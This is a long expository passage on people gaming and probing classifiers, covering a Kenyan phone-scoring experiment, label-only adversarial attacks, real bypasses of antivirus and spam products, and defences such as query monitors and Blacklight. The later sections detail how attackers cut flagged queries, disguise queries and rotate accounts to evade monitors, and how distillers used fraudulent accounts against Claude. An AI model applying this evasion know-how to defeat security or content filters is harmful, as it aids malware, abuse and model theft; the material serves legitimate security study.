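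The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and surveyed them about their income and other characteristics. They installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, but not the content of calls or texts. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so the app paid small rewards instead. In some weeks, participants received the same amount whatever they did, which showed their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid them for changing one behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text they sent. In the last part of the study, it offered them up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if a formula predicted from their phone use that they had a high income. Other versions of this challenge rewarded people for looking intelligent or for being active phone users. A random share of participants saw only the goal. The rest also saw the formula and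 a calculator that showed what they would earn.

The weeks that rewarded a single behaviour showed how easily people could change each habit. An extra cent per text led them to send about 25 more texts a week, but an extra cent for each person called during working hours raised the number of people they called by only 0.5.

The researchers turned these responses into costs by assuming that each further change is harder than the last. If changing a behaviour by an amount d costs ½cd², and the rule pays β per unit, the person's net gain is βd − ½cd². This is largest when

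d = β/c

so people change a behaviour more if the rule gives it more weight, and less if it is costly to change. In the study's online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues (2026) estimate c at 0.03 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one, measured in cents per squared action. Receiving more calls is harder because it requires other people's help. Participants differed as well. Those at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. As in the school example, these differences do the damage. If everyone sent ten fewer texts, the rule could simply allow for it.

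The standard rule for income came from LASSO, a common statistical method that keeps only the most useful features. It paid 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The researchers estimated that this deduction gives a typical person reason to send about 11 fewer texts a week. The adjusted rule used the weights that should work best after people respond to them. It reduced the deduction for sent texts to 0.107 cents, which would prevent only about three texts a week. It also dropped the payment for received texts and added a deduction of 0.121 cents for each text sent or received in the evening.

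The table shows the typical error in the weekly payment for the three goals combined, measured against what the participants' real characteristics called for.

| Situation | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natural behaviour | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| Rewards offered, rule secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Rewards offered, rule disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. When the adjusted rule was disclosed, its error was only 8% higher than the secret standard rule's. In the 2025 version, the first figure is still 23% and the second is 9.3%. The standard errors in that version imply plausible ranges of about 11% to 35% for the standard rule and 1% to 18% for the adjusted rule, so the size of the adjusted rule's advantage is uncertain.

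The rules were also poor predictors even before people adapted to them. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income and in intelligence, and the typical error was larger than the average payment of about $3. Participants stood to gain only a few dollars a week, and each figure for a disclosed rule is based on fewer than 260 weekly results. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to a disclosed formula and that a rule can be designed to allow for some of that response, but it is weaker evidence of how much accuracy a good credit score would lose.

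Few institutions could run an experiment like this to measure costs, so Björkegren and colleagues also built an income rule from the costs people reported when asked hypothetical questions. Their model predicts an error of $3.64 for this rule when disclosed, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for the rule based on measured costs. The survey answers did not improve the rule for intelligence.

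### How long a secret lasts

In the Kenyan results, both rules made smaller errors when participants couldn't see them, which favours secrecy on accuracy alone. Many technology companies defend their secrecy on these grounds, and Colombia's government concluded the same after 2003. Hardt and colleagues object that secrecy isn't a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often learn them from the decisions.

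The Kenyan figures give a rough idea of how long a secret must last to be worthwhile. A secret standard rule has an error of $4.00 until people discover it and $4.93 afterwards, while a published adjusted rule has an error of $4.31 throughout. The secret rule is more accurate on average only if it stays secret for more than about two-thirds of the time. An institution that prefers secrecy still has good reason to adjust its rule, because a secret adjusted rule does best, with an error of $3.80 before it leaks and $4.31 afterwards.

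The experiment probably overstates how well secrecy works, because participants learned only one payment a week. Someone with 30 SIM cards can collect answers much faster, so the rule stays secret only while the lender limits such queries.

Companies usually combine secrecy with retraining, which Lowd and Meek also considered promising for spam filters. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with a rule that relied mainly on one easily changed behaviour. Its average squared error was 0.25 on the training data and about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining on the altered behaviour shifted weight to other behaviours and reduced the error to about 1,500. But people then stopped changing the first behaviour, so it looked informative again, and the next round of retraining restored the original rule and its large error. The rule was still swinging back and forth after 1,000 rounds, whereas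 an adjusted rule had an error of about 7. The researchers chose settings in which gaming does great harm and assumed that the institution knew how the difficulty of changing behaviour varied, so the simulation shows that retraining can fail but doesn't measure how often.

Legal scholars have questioned whether the risk of gaming justifies secrecy in general. In 2018, Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky described gaming as a sequence of moves and countermoves. They treated secrecy as one possible countermove and weighed its effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal autonomy. Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argued in 2019 that institutions exaggerate the threat, because disclosure makes gaming possible only if people can change a feature without changing the quality it stands for, and only if doing so is worthwhile.

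This argument implies that a lender should decide separately for each feature whether to publish its weight, rather than publish or hide the whole rule. A lender in Nairobi would have reason to hide the weight it gives to sent texts. It would lose little by disclosing the weight on the average length of calls, since the estimates imply that people hardly changed this even when the app paid them to. But the rewards in the experiment were small, and people who wouldn't change a feature for a few dollars might change it to get a mortgage.

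### Guessing at a hidden rule

People who can't see a rule still adapt to what they believe it is. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) studied people who have to infer a hidden classifier from what happened to others. Their guesses can undo the adjustments that an institution makes for gaming. Suppose the school in the earlier example sets its threshold at 80 to allow for coaching, but doesn't publish it. A pupil at 60 hears of someone who got in with 75 and buys enough coaching to gain 15 points. The school rejects the pupil, who is qualified and would have paid to gain 20. Wrong guesses can also help the school. If it keeps a threshold of 60 secret, a pupil at 45 who believes it is 70 won't buy coaching, although 15 points would have been enough.

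An institution can also disclose part of its rule. Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider one that announces several possible classifiers, including the one it uses. Suppose the school sets its threshold at 70 but says only that it will be 70 or 80, and applicants think both equally likely. To them, a score of 70 now seems to give only a 50% chance of a place, which is worth just over $1,000. Pupils who pay $100 a point will therefore buy up to ten points, instead of up to 20 for a certain place. The school then admits pupils with an ability of at least 60 in the first group, 65 in the second and 70 in the third. With the same applicants as before, it wrongly rejects 150 qualified pupils and makes no other mistakes, compared with 200 mistakes for the best published threshold in the table.

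This works only while applicants think the threshold could really be 80. If it is 70 every year, they will learn to expect that. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, analyse this kind of learning. They point out that universities often publish past cutoff scores, so applicants know the old rules even if they don't know the current one.

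In Shao and colleagues' model, the institution judges one person at a time and can revise its rule after each decision. People respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a longer memory. Shao and colleagues compare the institution's worst-case number of mistakes when it hides its rules with the number when it reveals them. They prove that hiding the rules can multiply the mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In other conditions, hiding the rules multiplies the mistakes by k, the largest number of different starting profiles that people can turn into the same profile.

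The first factor reflects how slowly people with long memories respond to a correction. If γ is 0.9, a new rule must be in force for seven rounds before it makes up more than half of what people respond to. The second factor reflects what the institution can learn from its mistakes. If people can see the rule and know they can't pass, they have no reason to change their features, so the institution sees the real ones. If the rule is hidden, they may change their features in vain, and the institution can't tell which of the k profiles they started with.

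These are worst-case results for an institution that is still learning. Shao and colleagues assume that some rule would judge everyone correctly once they had adapted to it. An institution that used that rule from the start would make no mistakes, whether or not it revealed the rule. They also assume that the institution finds out what each person deserved, including those it rejected. A school seldom learns how a rejected pupil would have done, so it would find its mistakes more slowly whether its rule was secret or published.

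### When adapting means improving

Hardt and colleagues judge people by their original features, so their model treats every change as gaming. Björkegren and colleagues also leave out changes that affect the outcome itself, such as studying for an exam. If coaching in the school example taught pupils what the test is meant to measure, the school would want a pupil who rose from 50 to 60 and would have no reason to raise the threshold.

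Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan asked in 2018 when a rule can get people to improve even though they could game it instead. Suppose a course has an exam and coursework, and an hour of study raises both marks by one point. An hour spent on exam tricks raises only the exam mark, and an hour of copying raises only the coursework mark, each by 1.5 points. If only the exam counts towards the grade, students gain most from the tricks. If both marks count equally, students gain most from studying, because an hour of study adds two points to the total and an hour of either kind of gaming adds 1.5.

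Suppose that a writing tool lets students gain four points of coursework per hour of copying. They can now match an hour of study with 40 minutes of tricks and 15 minutes of copying, which saves five minutes. No choice of weights can make studying the best option, because students can get the same marks with less effort by gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a weighted sum of the features is enough to encourage the desired effort as long as no other combination of activities achieves the same result with less effort. Otherwise, the institution has to measure something else, for example by having students write their coursework under supervision.

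Rewarding effort also achieves little if the feature doesn't affect the quality the institution cares about. Children from homes with many books may do well because their parents read to them, and then buying books would change nothing. *Gaming Helps!*, a 2021 paper by Yahav Bechavod and colleagues, proposes using people's responses to learn which features affect the outcome. If a school publishes a rule that rewards owning books, families buy them. If their children then do no better in class, the school learns that books were only a sign of something else and can move the weight to other features. This works only if the institution can observe outcomes after people change their features. A lender, for example, can see whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have.

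Gaming can make a rule more accurate even when nobody improves. Björkegren and colleagues show this in a simulation where the people the institution wants to select also find it easiest to change their behaviour. For example, if able pupils pick up test tricks faster than others, coaching widens the gap in scores between the two groups, so the test separates them better.

Secrecy is likely to hinder improvement more than it hinders gaming. Someone who games a rule can try many easy changes and keep whichever works. Learning a skill or paying off a debt can take months, and few people would do it just to see whether a hidden rule rewards it. The participants in Nairobi who knew only that they should look like high earners had trouble even with simple habits. High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts, but on average these participants made fewer calls and sent more texts. Those who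 saw the formula moved in the rewarded direction, although both groups' averages are too imprecise to rule out no change.

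## Probing neural networks and security products, 2009 to 2025

The proofs that probing works for flat and convex boundaries don't extend to neural networks, which now classify images, files and web pages. A neural network passes an input through many layers of simple calculations, using weights learned from examples, to produce a score for each class. People can still probe one when they see only the label it assigns, because its boundary is often nearly flat over short distances.

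### Following a boundary one label at a time

Researchers developed many of these methods on photographs. A digital photograph is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each colour at each point, and people hardly notice if all the numbers change slightly. Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph as a dog. An attacker wants a version that looks the same to people but gets any other label.

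An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate its gradient, which gives the direction of change that lowers the score for "dog" fastest, but one who sees only labels has to find a good direction by experiment. Researchers call the label-only approach a decision-based attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues describe a procedure that most such attacks share. The attacker blends the photograph of the dog with a second picture that the network labels as something else, then uses a binary search to find the blend at which the label changes. At first, this blend looks very different from the photograph.

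The attacker then tries many small random changes to the blend. If the boundary is flat nearby, about half of them produce the label "dog". One answer reveals very little, but if the attacker reverses the changes that produced "dog" and averages them with the rest, the result points roughly straight away from the "dog" region. The attacker moves the blend a little in that direction, then searches back towards the photograph for the boundary, and usually meets it closer to the photograph than before. After enough rounds, the blend looks almost the same as the photograph.

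Nelson and colleagues' exponential result for straight-line distances doesn't rule this out, because it applies to the worst possible boundary and to an attacker who must come close to the smallest change that works. A decision-based attacker accepts any change that is small enough, and has no guarantee of finding one. On real networks, these attacks have taken from a few hundred queries to more than 100,000.

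### From 100,000 queries to a few hundred

Wieland Brendel and colleagues introduced the first of these attacks, the Boundary Attack, in 2017. It takes random steps near the boundary, without estimating a direction, and keeps the ones that bring the picture closer to the original. It needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later attacks needed between a tenth and a thousandth as many.

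Debenedetti and colleagues compared several attacks on a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They counted how many queries each attack needed to shrink the median change to a set size. Some attacks keep the overall change small, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures. Others limit the largest change to any single pixel value, here to 8 brightness levels out of 255. ImageNet has no forbidden class, so they counted a query as flagged if the network still gave the picture its original label.

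| Attack | Measure of change | Median queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Overall | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | Overall | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | Overall | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | Overall | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | Largest | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | Largest | 328 | 244 | 74% |

In this comparison, the Boundary Attack needed only 4,555 queries and HopSkipJump needed 1,752, about 2.6 times fewer. The drop from 100,000 to 1,752 is therefore partly because the two figures were measured differently. The other large reduction comes from RayS, which needs about 11 times fewer queries than HopSkipJump when both limit the largest change.

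RayS saves queries by searching far fewer possibilities. It moves every number in the picture up or down by the same amount, and searches for a better pattern by reversing the direction for a whole rectangle of pixels at once. It quickly finds a fairly small change but is bad at finding a very small one, and HopSkipJump does better if the attacker can make enough queries.

### What a flag costs

Because a flagged query can lead to suspension, Debenedetti and colleagues object to ranking attacks by their total number of queries. They propose this formula instead:

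cost = total queries × base cost + flagged queries × flag cost

Every query incurs the base cost, and each flagged query also incurs the flag cost. HopSkipJump makes 1,752 queries, 953 of them flagged. If the base cost were $0.001 and the flag cost $1, the attack would cost 1,752 × $0.001 + 953 × $1, or about $955. Without the flag cost, it would cost $1.75.

Debenedetti and colleagues estimated real costs from the published rules of two social networks in 2023. Facebook stopped users from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let them upload up to 1,000 photos to an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which they took to mean five to ten. They concluded that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one, assuming that the attacker's main expense is setting up new accounts. The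 example above uses a ratio of 1,000, the bottom of this range.

Unlike a social network, a company that sells classification as a service has no reason to punish customers for flagged queries. Customers send it indecent pictures to find out which ones to remove, and it charges the same for every query. Debenedetti and colleagues note that earlier researchers who tried decision-based attacks on real systems chose services like this, which did not appear to monitor queries for inappropriate content. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how well the same attacks would work against a social network.

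### Fewer flags, more queries

An attacker can trigger fewer flags by making more queries. Suppose there are 10,000 equally spaced blends between a picture that passes and one that the classifier flags. A binary search finds the boundary in about 14 queries, about half of which are flagged. Starting from the picture that passes and moving one step at a time triggers only one flag but can take 10,000 queries. An attacker who can accept two flags can move 100 steps at a time until the first flag, return to the last blend that passed, and continue in single steps until the second. This takes at most about 200 queries.

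Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this is the same as the well-known puzzle of finding, with only one or two eggs, the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. They rebuilt several attacks around such searches.

The method works well for RayS, which uses 64% of its queries to measure distances to the boundary. On ImageNet, the cautious version needed 103 flagged queries instead of 244, but about 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. At the prices in the example, its cost falls from $244 to about $103. A version that searches in two stages had 1.77 times fewer flagged queries than the original and 8% fewer unflagged ones, so it is cheaper whatever a flag costs.

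HopSkipJump is much harder to adapt. It uses 93% of its queries to test random changes, and the attacker can't predict which side of the boundary a random change will land on. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced these tests with distance measurements, which reveal more per flag but take thousands of unflagged queries each. Flags fell by a factor of 1.56, while unflagged queries rose by a factor of about 1,400. Applying these factors to the medians in the table gives about 610 flags and 1.1 million other queries. The adapted attack would cost about $1,700 in the example, compared with $955 for the original. It would be cheaper than the original only if a flag cost more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary query.

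Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli make a similar criticism in *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), arguing that Debenedetti's group treated unflagged queries as if they required no resources. For example, an attacker on X, formerly Twitter, who makes 100 flagged queries might lose ten accounts. If the attacker also makes a million unflagged queries, they need about 400 more accounts to stay within the limit of 2,400 posts a day.

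Salmani and colleagues adjust the search to the penalty for a flag. If that penalty is nine times the penalty for an ordinary query, the attacker tests a point a tenth of the way from the safe end of the range instead of the middle. A flag is then less likely, but it rules out nine-tenths of the range, while a safe answer rules out only a tenth. If the penalties are equal, the method is a binary search, and as the penalty for a flag rises, it approaches the one-step-at-a-time search. When a flag carries 1,000 times the penalty of other queries, a binary search incurs about 2.5 times the total penalty of the adjusted search.

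Salmani and colleagues also found a way to keep HopSkipJump's random tests. The attacker makes the random changes from a point slightly inside the safe region instead of on the boundary, so fewer of them are flagged, and gives the flagged ones more weight in the average. To compare attacks, they counted each flagged query as equal to a set number of unflagged ones. They report that their attacks had a lower total than earlier ones for every number they tried, by up to 40% in some settings. This is a modest reduction for an attacker who may need hundreds of flagged queries for one picture.

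### A commercial image filter

Few researchers have tested such attacks on a product they don't control. Debenedetti and colleagues tried the RayS attack on a commercial detector of indecent images, using 200 pictures. Earlier studies of commercial systems had used three to five because the queries cost so much. The detector rated each picture from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as a flag.

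The detector was much harder to evade than the laboratory networks. A real service accepts only whole brightness levels, while the attacks normally use far smaller steps to measure progress. The researchers had to allow changes of 32 brightness levels, four times as large as in the ImageNet comparison. These changes were noticeable but left the pictures recognisably indecent.

The original RayS needed 225 queries for a typical picture, 172 of which were flagged. The cautious version needed 311, with 79 flagged. Applying Facebook's rule and assuming that the attacker drops each account after seven violations, the researchers estimated that the original attack would use up 25 accounts for one picture and the cautious version 12. That might be worth the effort for an advertisement that thousands of people will see, but hardly for a single private post. The detector imposed no penalties, and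 the experiment didn't test whether a platform would notice the same person opening 12 accounts.

### Private tests for malware

People who write malicious software, or malware, can avoid detection by paying for private tests. Counter-antivirus services check a customer's file against many antivirus products and report which ones detect it. The customer can then alter the file and submit it again. Scan4You was selling such tests by 2009.

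On 27 May 2025, American authorities seized four domains that offered tools of this kind, and their server, in an operation with Dutch and Finnish police. *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* (2025), a statement by the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, describes sites that sold both counter-antivirus tests and "crypting", which uses software to disguise malware from antivirus programs. Investigators made undercover purchases and concluded that the services were designed for crime. Court documents allege that email addresses and other data linked the services to known ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment. The Record, a news site, identified one of the services as AVCheck, which Dutch police called one of the largest counter-antivirus services that criminals use internationally.

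In the cost formula, such a service brings the cost of a flag close to zero. Customers pay to learn which products detect their malware, so the service presumably doesn't pass their files on to the antivirus companies. If a file fails the test, the customer loses only the fee and the work of altering it. The customer also needs to worry less about transfer, because the service tests the file on the commercial products themselves. But a victim's computer may have newer updates or other defences that the test doesn't include.

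The official statement gives no prices, customer numbers or success rates. It is good evidence that criminals were willing to pay for private probing on a large scale, but not of how often files that passed the tests later infected victims.

### Scores in email headers

Some security products reveal much more than a label. Proofpoint's email protection system wrote its scores into message headers, much as SpamAssassin does. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an attacker could collect these scores, build a copy of the classifier from them, and use it to evade the system. The entry covers versions of the product up to 8 September 2019.

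Anyone who can read the headers of ordinary, harmless mail that has passed through the system can learn from the scores in them, and may be able to build much of the copy without sending a query that gets flagged.

Despite the researchers' success, INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 3.7 out of 10, or low. An older version of the scale rates it 4.3, or medium. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) points out that the engine detects spam and commonly works alongside a second scoring service. If the second service also judges the message, a good score from the engine the researchers copied may not be enough to get it delivered.

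### Harmless text and an antivirus program

In July 2019, two researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber showed that they could make the antivirus program CylancePROTECT accept most known malware by adding a selected list of text strings to the end of the file. CylancePROTECT used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. The strings were connected with a particular video game, which the product had in effect learned to classify as safe. The spam filters of 2004 had a similar weakness, since spammers could add good words to a message without changing its harmful part.

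SecurityWeek reported that in many cases a file's score moved from −900 (clearly malicious) to 900 (harmless). Reported success rates vary. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes the researchers' claim that the method worked for all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. SecurityWeek puts the figure for the larger sample at just over 83%. Cylance's own tests gave 50%, according to CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice from an American centre that coordinates responses to security flaws. The notice adds that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

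One of the researchers told SearchSecurity that the project took about a week, including the write-up. The work doesn't need to be repeated, because once somebody has found the strings, even an unskilled attacker can add them to any malicious file. Part of the product also runs on customers' computers, so anyone with a copy can test files on it without sending a suspicious query to a server.

BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, disputed press reports of a "universal bypass". It said the technique could bypass one component of the product in certain circumstances, and that other components, such as script control and memory protection, were also part of the defence. By 21 July, three days after the disclosure, it had begun to deploy a fix automatically. The company added checks for tampering with the features, trained the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and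 removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

CERT/CC expected the fix to block these strings and make similar ones harder to find. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering, and that similar analysis would probably work on other companies' products. It based this on the success of similar attacks on image classifiers, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence about whether file structure makes manipulation harder. It advised customers to add other layers of detection rather than rely on the fix.

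### Do real attackers use these algorithms?

The Cylance researchers needed a week of analysis and a list of strings, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they traced the classifier's decision boundary step by step. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that abundant evidence suggests attackers use simple tactics, and that security companies have therefore given little priority to defences against the more elaborate attacks in the research literature.

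Researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from an input optimised to fool a classifier. This is weak evidence on its own, because an evasion appears there only if somebody notices and reports it, and a spammer whose messages get through has no reason to publicise it.

Apruzzese and colleagues also conducted the study of altered phishing pages that NIST mentions. In slides for a 2023 talk, they report that the detector was uncertain about 9,000 pages in July 2022 alone, roughly twice the number NIST gives. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, so much of its uncertainty may have come from pages that nobody had designed to confuse it. The alterations that the researchers did find used tricks known for decades.

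Their account of Facebook's spam detection gives another reason to doubt that decision-based attacks would work as published. The system's first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including repeated queries, and few events reach the deep neural network at the bottom. The final decision combines several layers and isn't immediate, so spammers don't get the prompt, consistent label for each of hundreds of inputs that a decision-based attack requires.

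A 2021 contest allowed a more direct comparison of skill and automated search. In *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, the security company CUJO AI reports that nine participants tried to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, earning one point each time a page got past a detector. Ties went to whoever had used fewer queries, and submitting every page to every detector once took 70 queries. Four participants reached the maximum of 70 points, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winner needed fewer than five queries per success, while RayS needed 328 to alter one photograph, but the tasks are too different for the ratio to mean much.

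According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of the field. One team explained on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, that it had considered training copies of the detectors. But a rival had already earned full marks with 343 queries, and copying would have taken far more, so the team relied on expertise and "pure chance" instead. A limit on queries seems to have led people to use informed guessing rather than systematic methods. The query count also excludes working time, and the organisers' own tests suggested that a full score would take a few days of intense effort.

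Researchers seldom measure the money and effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. An attack that takes 2,000 queries and no thought could cost a criminal less than one that takes 30 queries and a week of an expert's time, but the second ranks higher in the published figures.

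Attackers can also combine expertise with automated search. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) describes an attack on phishing detectors that uses hand-designed changes to a page's code, which leave the page looking and working the same. An algorithm chooses among these changes based on the detector's outputs. With just 30 queries, the attack ruined the performance of the leading detectors in the researchers' tests. The hand-designed changes probably account for most of the saving in queries, since the algorithm never wastes one on a page that no longer works. This was a laboratory result, but once somebody has written such a program, others can use it without the expertise.

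The line between an algorithm and guesswork is also less clear than the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper suggests. The original Boundary Attack computes no gradient. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, as a patient spammer does. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the objection by assuming that an attacker without gradients would follow much the same strategy as one with them, choosing candidates at random and keeping the best. It gives no evidence about what criminals do.

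The objection still applied in 2026 to systems that outsiders can't query. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which deals with software that watches a network for intruders, considers gradient-based attacks on such systems impractical. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of any known case, so it adds a second opinion but no new evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues ended their own talk by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

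The evidence is fairly convincing that few attackers were using the published algorithms up to 2022, but attackers could probe without them. AVCheck's customers submitted files, read the results and tried again, and they didn't need an efficient algorithm if being flagged did them almost no harm. The number of queries matters most when being flagged does the attacker serious harm and the classifier's owner can see the queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that probing gives defenders an opportunity, because an attacker has to send several queries, whether calculated or guessed, before finding an input that works. This applies only to queries that reach the defender, and a malware author who tests privately may send the real target nothing until the file is finished.

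## Defences that limit, monitor or randomise the answers, 2019 to 2026

A classifier's owner can make probing harder, without changing the classifier's rule, by controlling who can submit queries, how many they can submit and what answers they get. These measures also withhold something from honest users, so they are worthwhile only if they hinder probers much more than they hinder everyone else.

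### Limits on queries and accounts

A rate limit caps how many queries an account can make in a given time. Providers have to set it high enough for their busiest honest customers, so it may hardly slow a prober. In 2019, Google's image-labelling service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute, according to *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019). At that rate, HopSkipJump, the label-only attack that typically needed 1,752 queries to alter a photograph, would take less than a minute. A limit of ten queries a day would extend the attack to almost six months, but nobody could use the service to sort a photo collection. Strict limits work best where honest people rarely need a second query, as with job applications.

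A limit per account also achieves little if an attacker can easily open many accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reports more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes them to three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Their aim was to copy a model's abilities by training other models on its answers, not to game a classifier. The figures are the company's own, and Fortune (2026) reported them as an allegation.

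The total averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a daily chatbot user could reach in a few months. A cap low enough to stop the average fraudulent account would also stop many regular customers. Use was uneven, though, and Moonshot made 3.4 million exchanges through only hundreds of accounts. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

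The accounts were detected mainly by what they had in common, such as payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on the same prompt. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most. Identity checks make accounts harder to get, but students, researchers and small companies have to go through them too.

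### A charge for each application

Consumer credit in the United States shows how a system can penalise repeated queries when it knows who is making them. When someone applies for a loan or credit card, the lender usually makes a hard inquiry, a check that stays on the applicant's credit report for two years and typically lowers their credit score by a few points. The next lender sees both the inquiry and the lower score, so a failed application elsewhere could push an applicant from just above that lender's cutoff to below it. The applicant can't avoid this penalty by opening a new account.

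Lenders count inquiries because people who apply for a lot of credit are more likely to default, so any effect on probing is a by-product. The penalty also falls on honest people, especially those who are turned down and have to apply again. To reduce this problem and let borrowers compare offers, scoring formulas commonly count several inquiries for a mortgage or car loan within a few weeks as one. Many lenders also offer a preliminary check that doesn't affect the score. This helps borrowers, but it also lets a prober make some queries without penalty.

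### Runs of similar queries

Most label-only attacks repeatedly make small changes to one input, so their queries resemble each other. Chen and colleagues built a monitor to detect this pattern. It uses a separate neural network to turn every picture into a list of 256 numbers. They trained this network to produce similar lists for a picture and its shifted, rotated or brightened copies, and different lists for unrelated pictures.

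For each new query, the monitor finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the monitor reports an attack and the provider cancels the account. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs, the Boundary Attack still succeeded every time against the monitor, but took about 14,700 queries on average and triggered the monitor 288 times. An attacker would thus have needed nearly 300 accounts to alter one photograph. NES, an attack that estimates the direction of change from many nearby samples, took about 325,000 queries and triggered the monitor 6,377 times.

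Both results amount to one detection every 51 queries, the highest rate possible, because the monitor needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and starts afresh after each detection. In effect, it limits each account to about 50 similar queries. RayS needed only 328 queries in a later test on larger photographs, and an attack that short would probably use up only about six accounts.

An attacker who knows about the monitor can disguise each query, for example by changing the picture's brightness, in the hope that the classifier will give the same answer but the monitor will treat the picture as a different one. Chen and colleagues tried several simple disguises on the NES attack. These often spoiled the attack, which succeeded in 55% of cases at best and still triggered the monitor more than 100 times on average. With disguises produced by a trained neural network, the attack succeeded in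 76% of cases and triggered the monitor 97 times. The same attack triggered a simpler monitor, which compared pictures pixel by pixel, only 12 times.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much money or time an attacker would need to avoid those 97 detections with a single account. If the provider keeps each account's last 10,000 queries, the attacker has to submit enough harmless pictures before each detection would occur to push the attack queries out of the record. This would take about 970,000 queries and cost around $1,500 at Google's prices, compared with $20 without the monitor. If the provider keeps all queries for 100 hours, waiting for them to expire each time would take more than a year. But an attacker who can open new accounts for a dollar each would pay about $97 on top of the $20. A network of 20,000 accounts would be enough to attack about 200 photographs.

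### Fingerprints shared across accounts

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that compares each query with recent queries from all accounts, so switching accounts doesn't help an attacker. The system first rounds the brightness values in a picture to coarse steps, which removes very small changes. It then turns each overlapping strip of 20 or 50 values into a code, using a function that nobody can feasibly reverse and a secret value that changes regularly. Fifty of these codes make up the picture's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of an earlier picture, the system flags the query.

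Blacklight rejects flagged queries rather than banning accounts, so a user who is flagged by mistake loses one answer but can keep using the service. This works only if the system catches nearly all of an attack's queries, because the attacker can also keep sending them.

Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four image classifiers. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded, usually within seven queries. It flagged at least 95% of the queries from four of the attacks, and between 62% and 95% from the fifth, the Boundary Attack. When it rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The older monitor by Chen and colleagues flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries on CIFAR-10, as expected from a system that reacts once in 51 queries. Against that monitor, between 78% and 100% of attacks succeeded if the attacker kept switching accounts.

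Blacklight has to clear its records periodically to save space. An attacker could stop after each rejection and resume after the next reset, but with daily resets, even the fastest attack would take 1,092 days, or about three years, for one picture.

Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary pictures, but a service with 10 million queries a day could reject up to 10,000 of them at that rate. Attackers who accepted more visible changes evaded it more often. When they could make changes four times as large as usual, Blacklight detected only 40% of the Boundary and HopSkipJump attacks. Lowering the threshold for a flag from more than 25 matches to more than 15 raised detection of the Boundary Attack to 95% but left HopSkipJump at 40%. It also increased the share of ordinary pictures flagged to 0.74%, or 74,000 a day in the same example.

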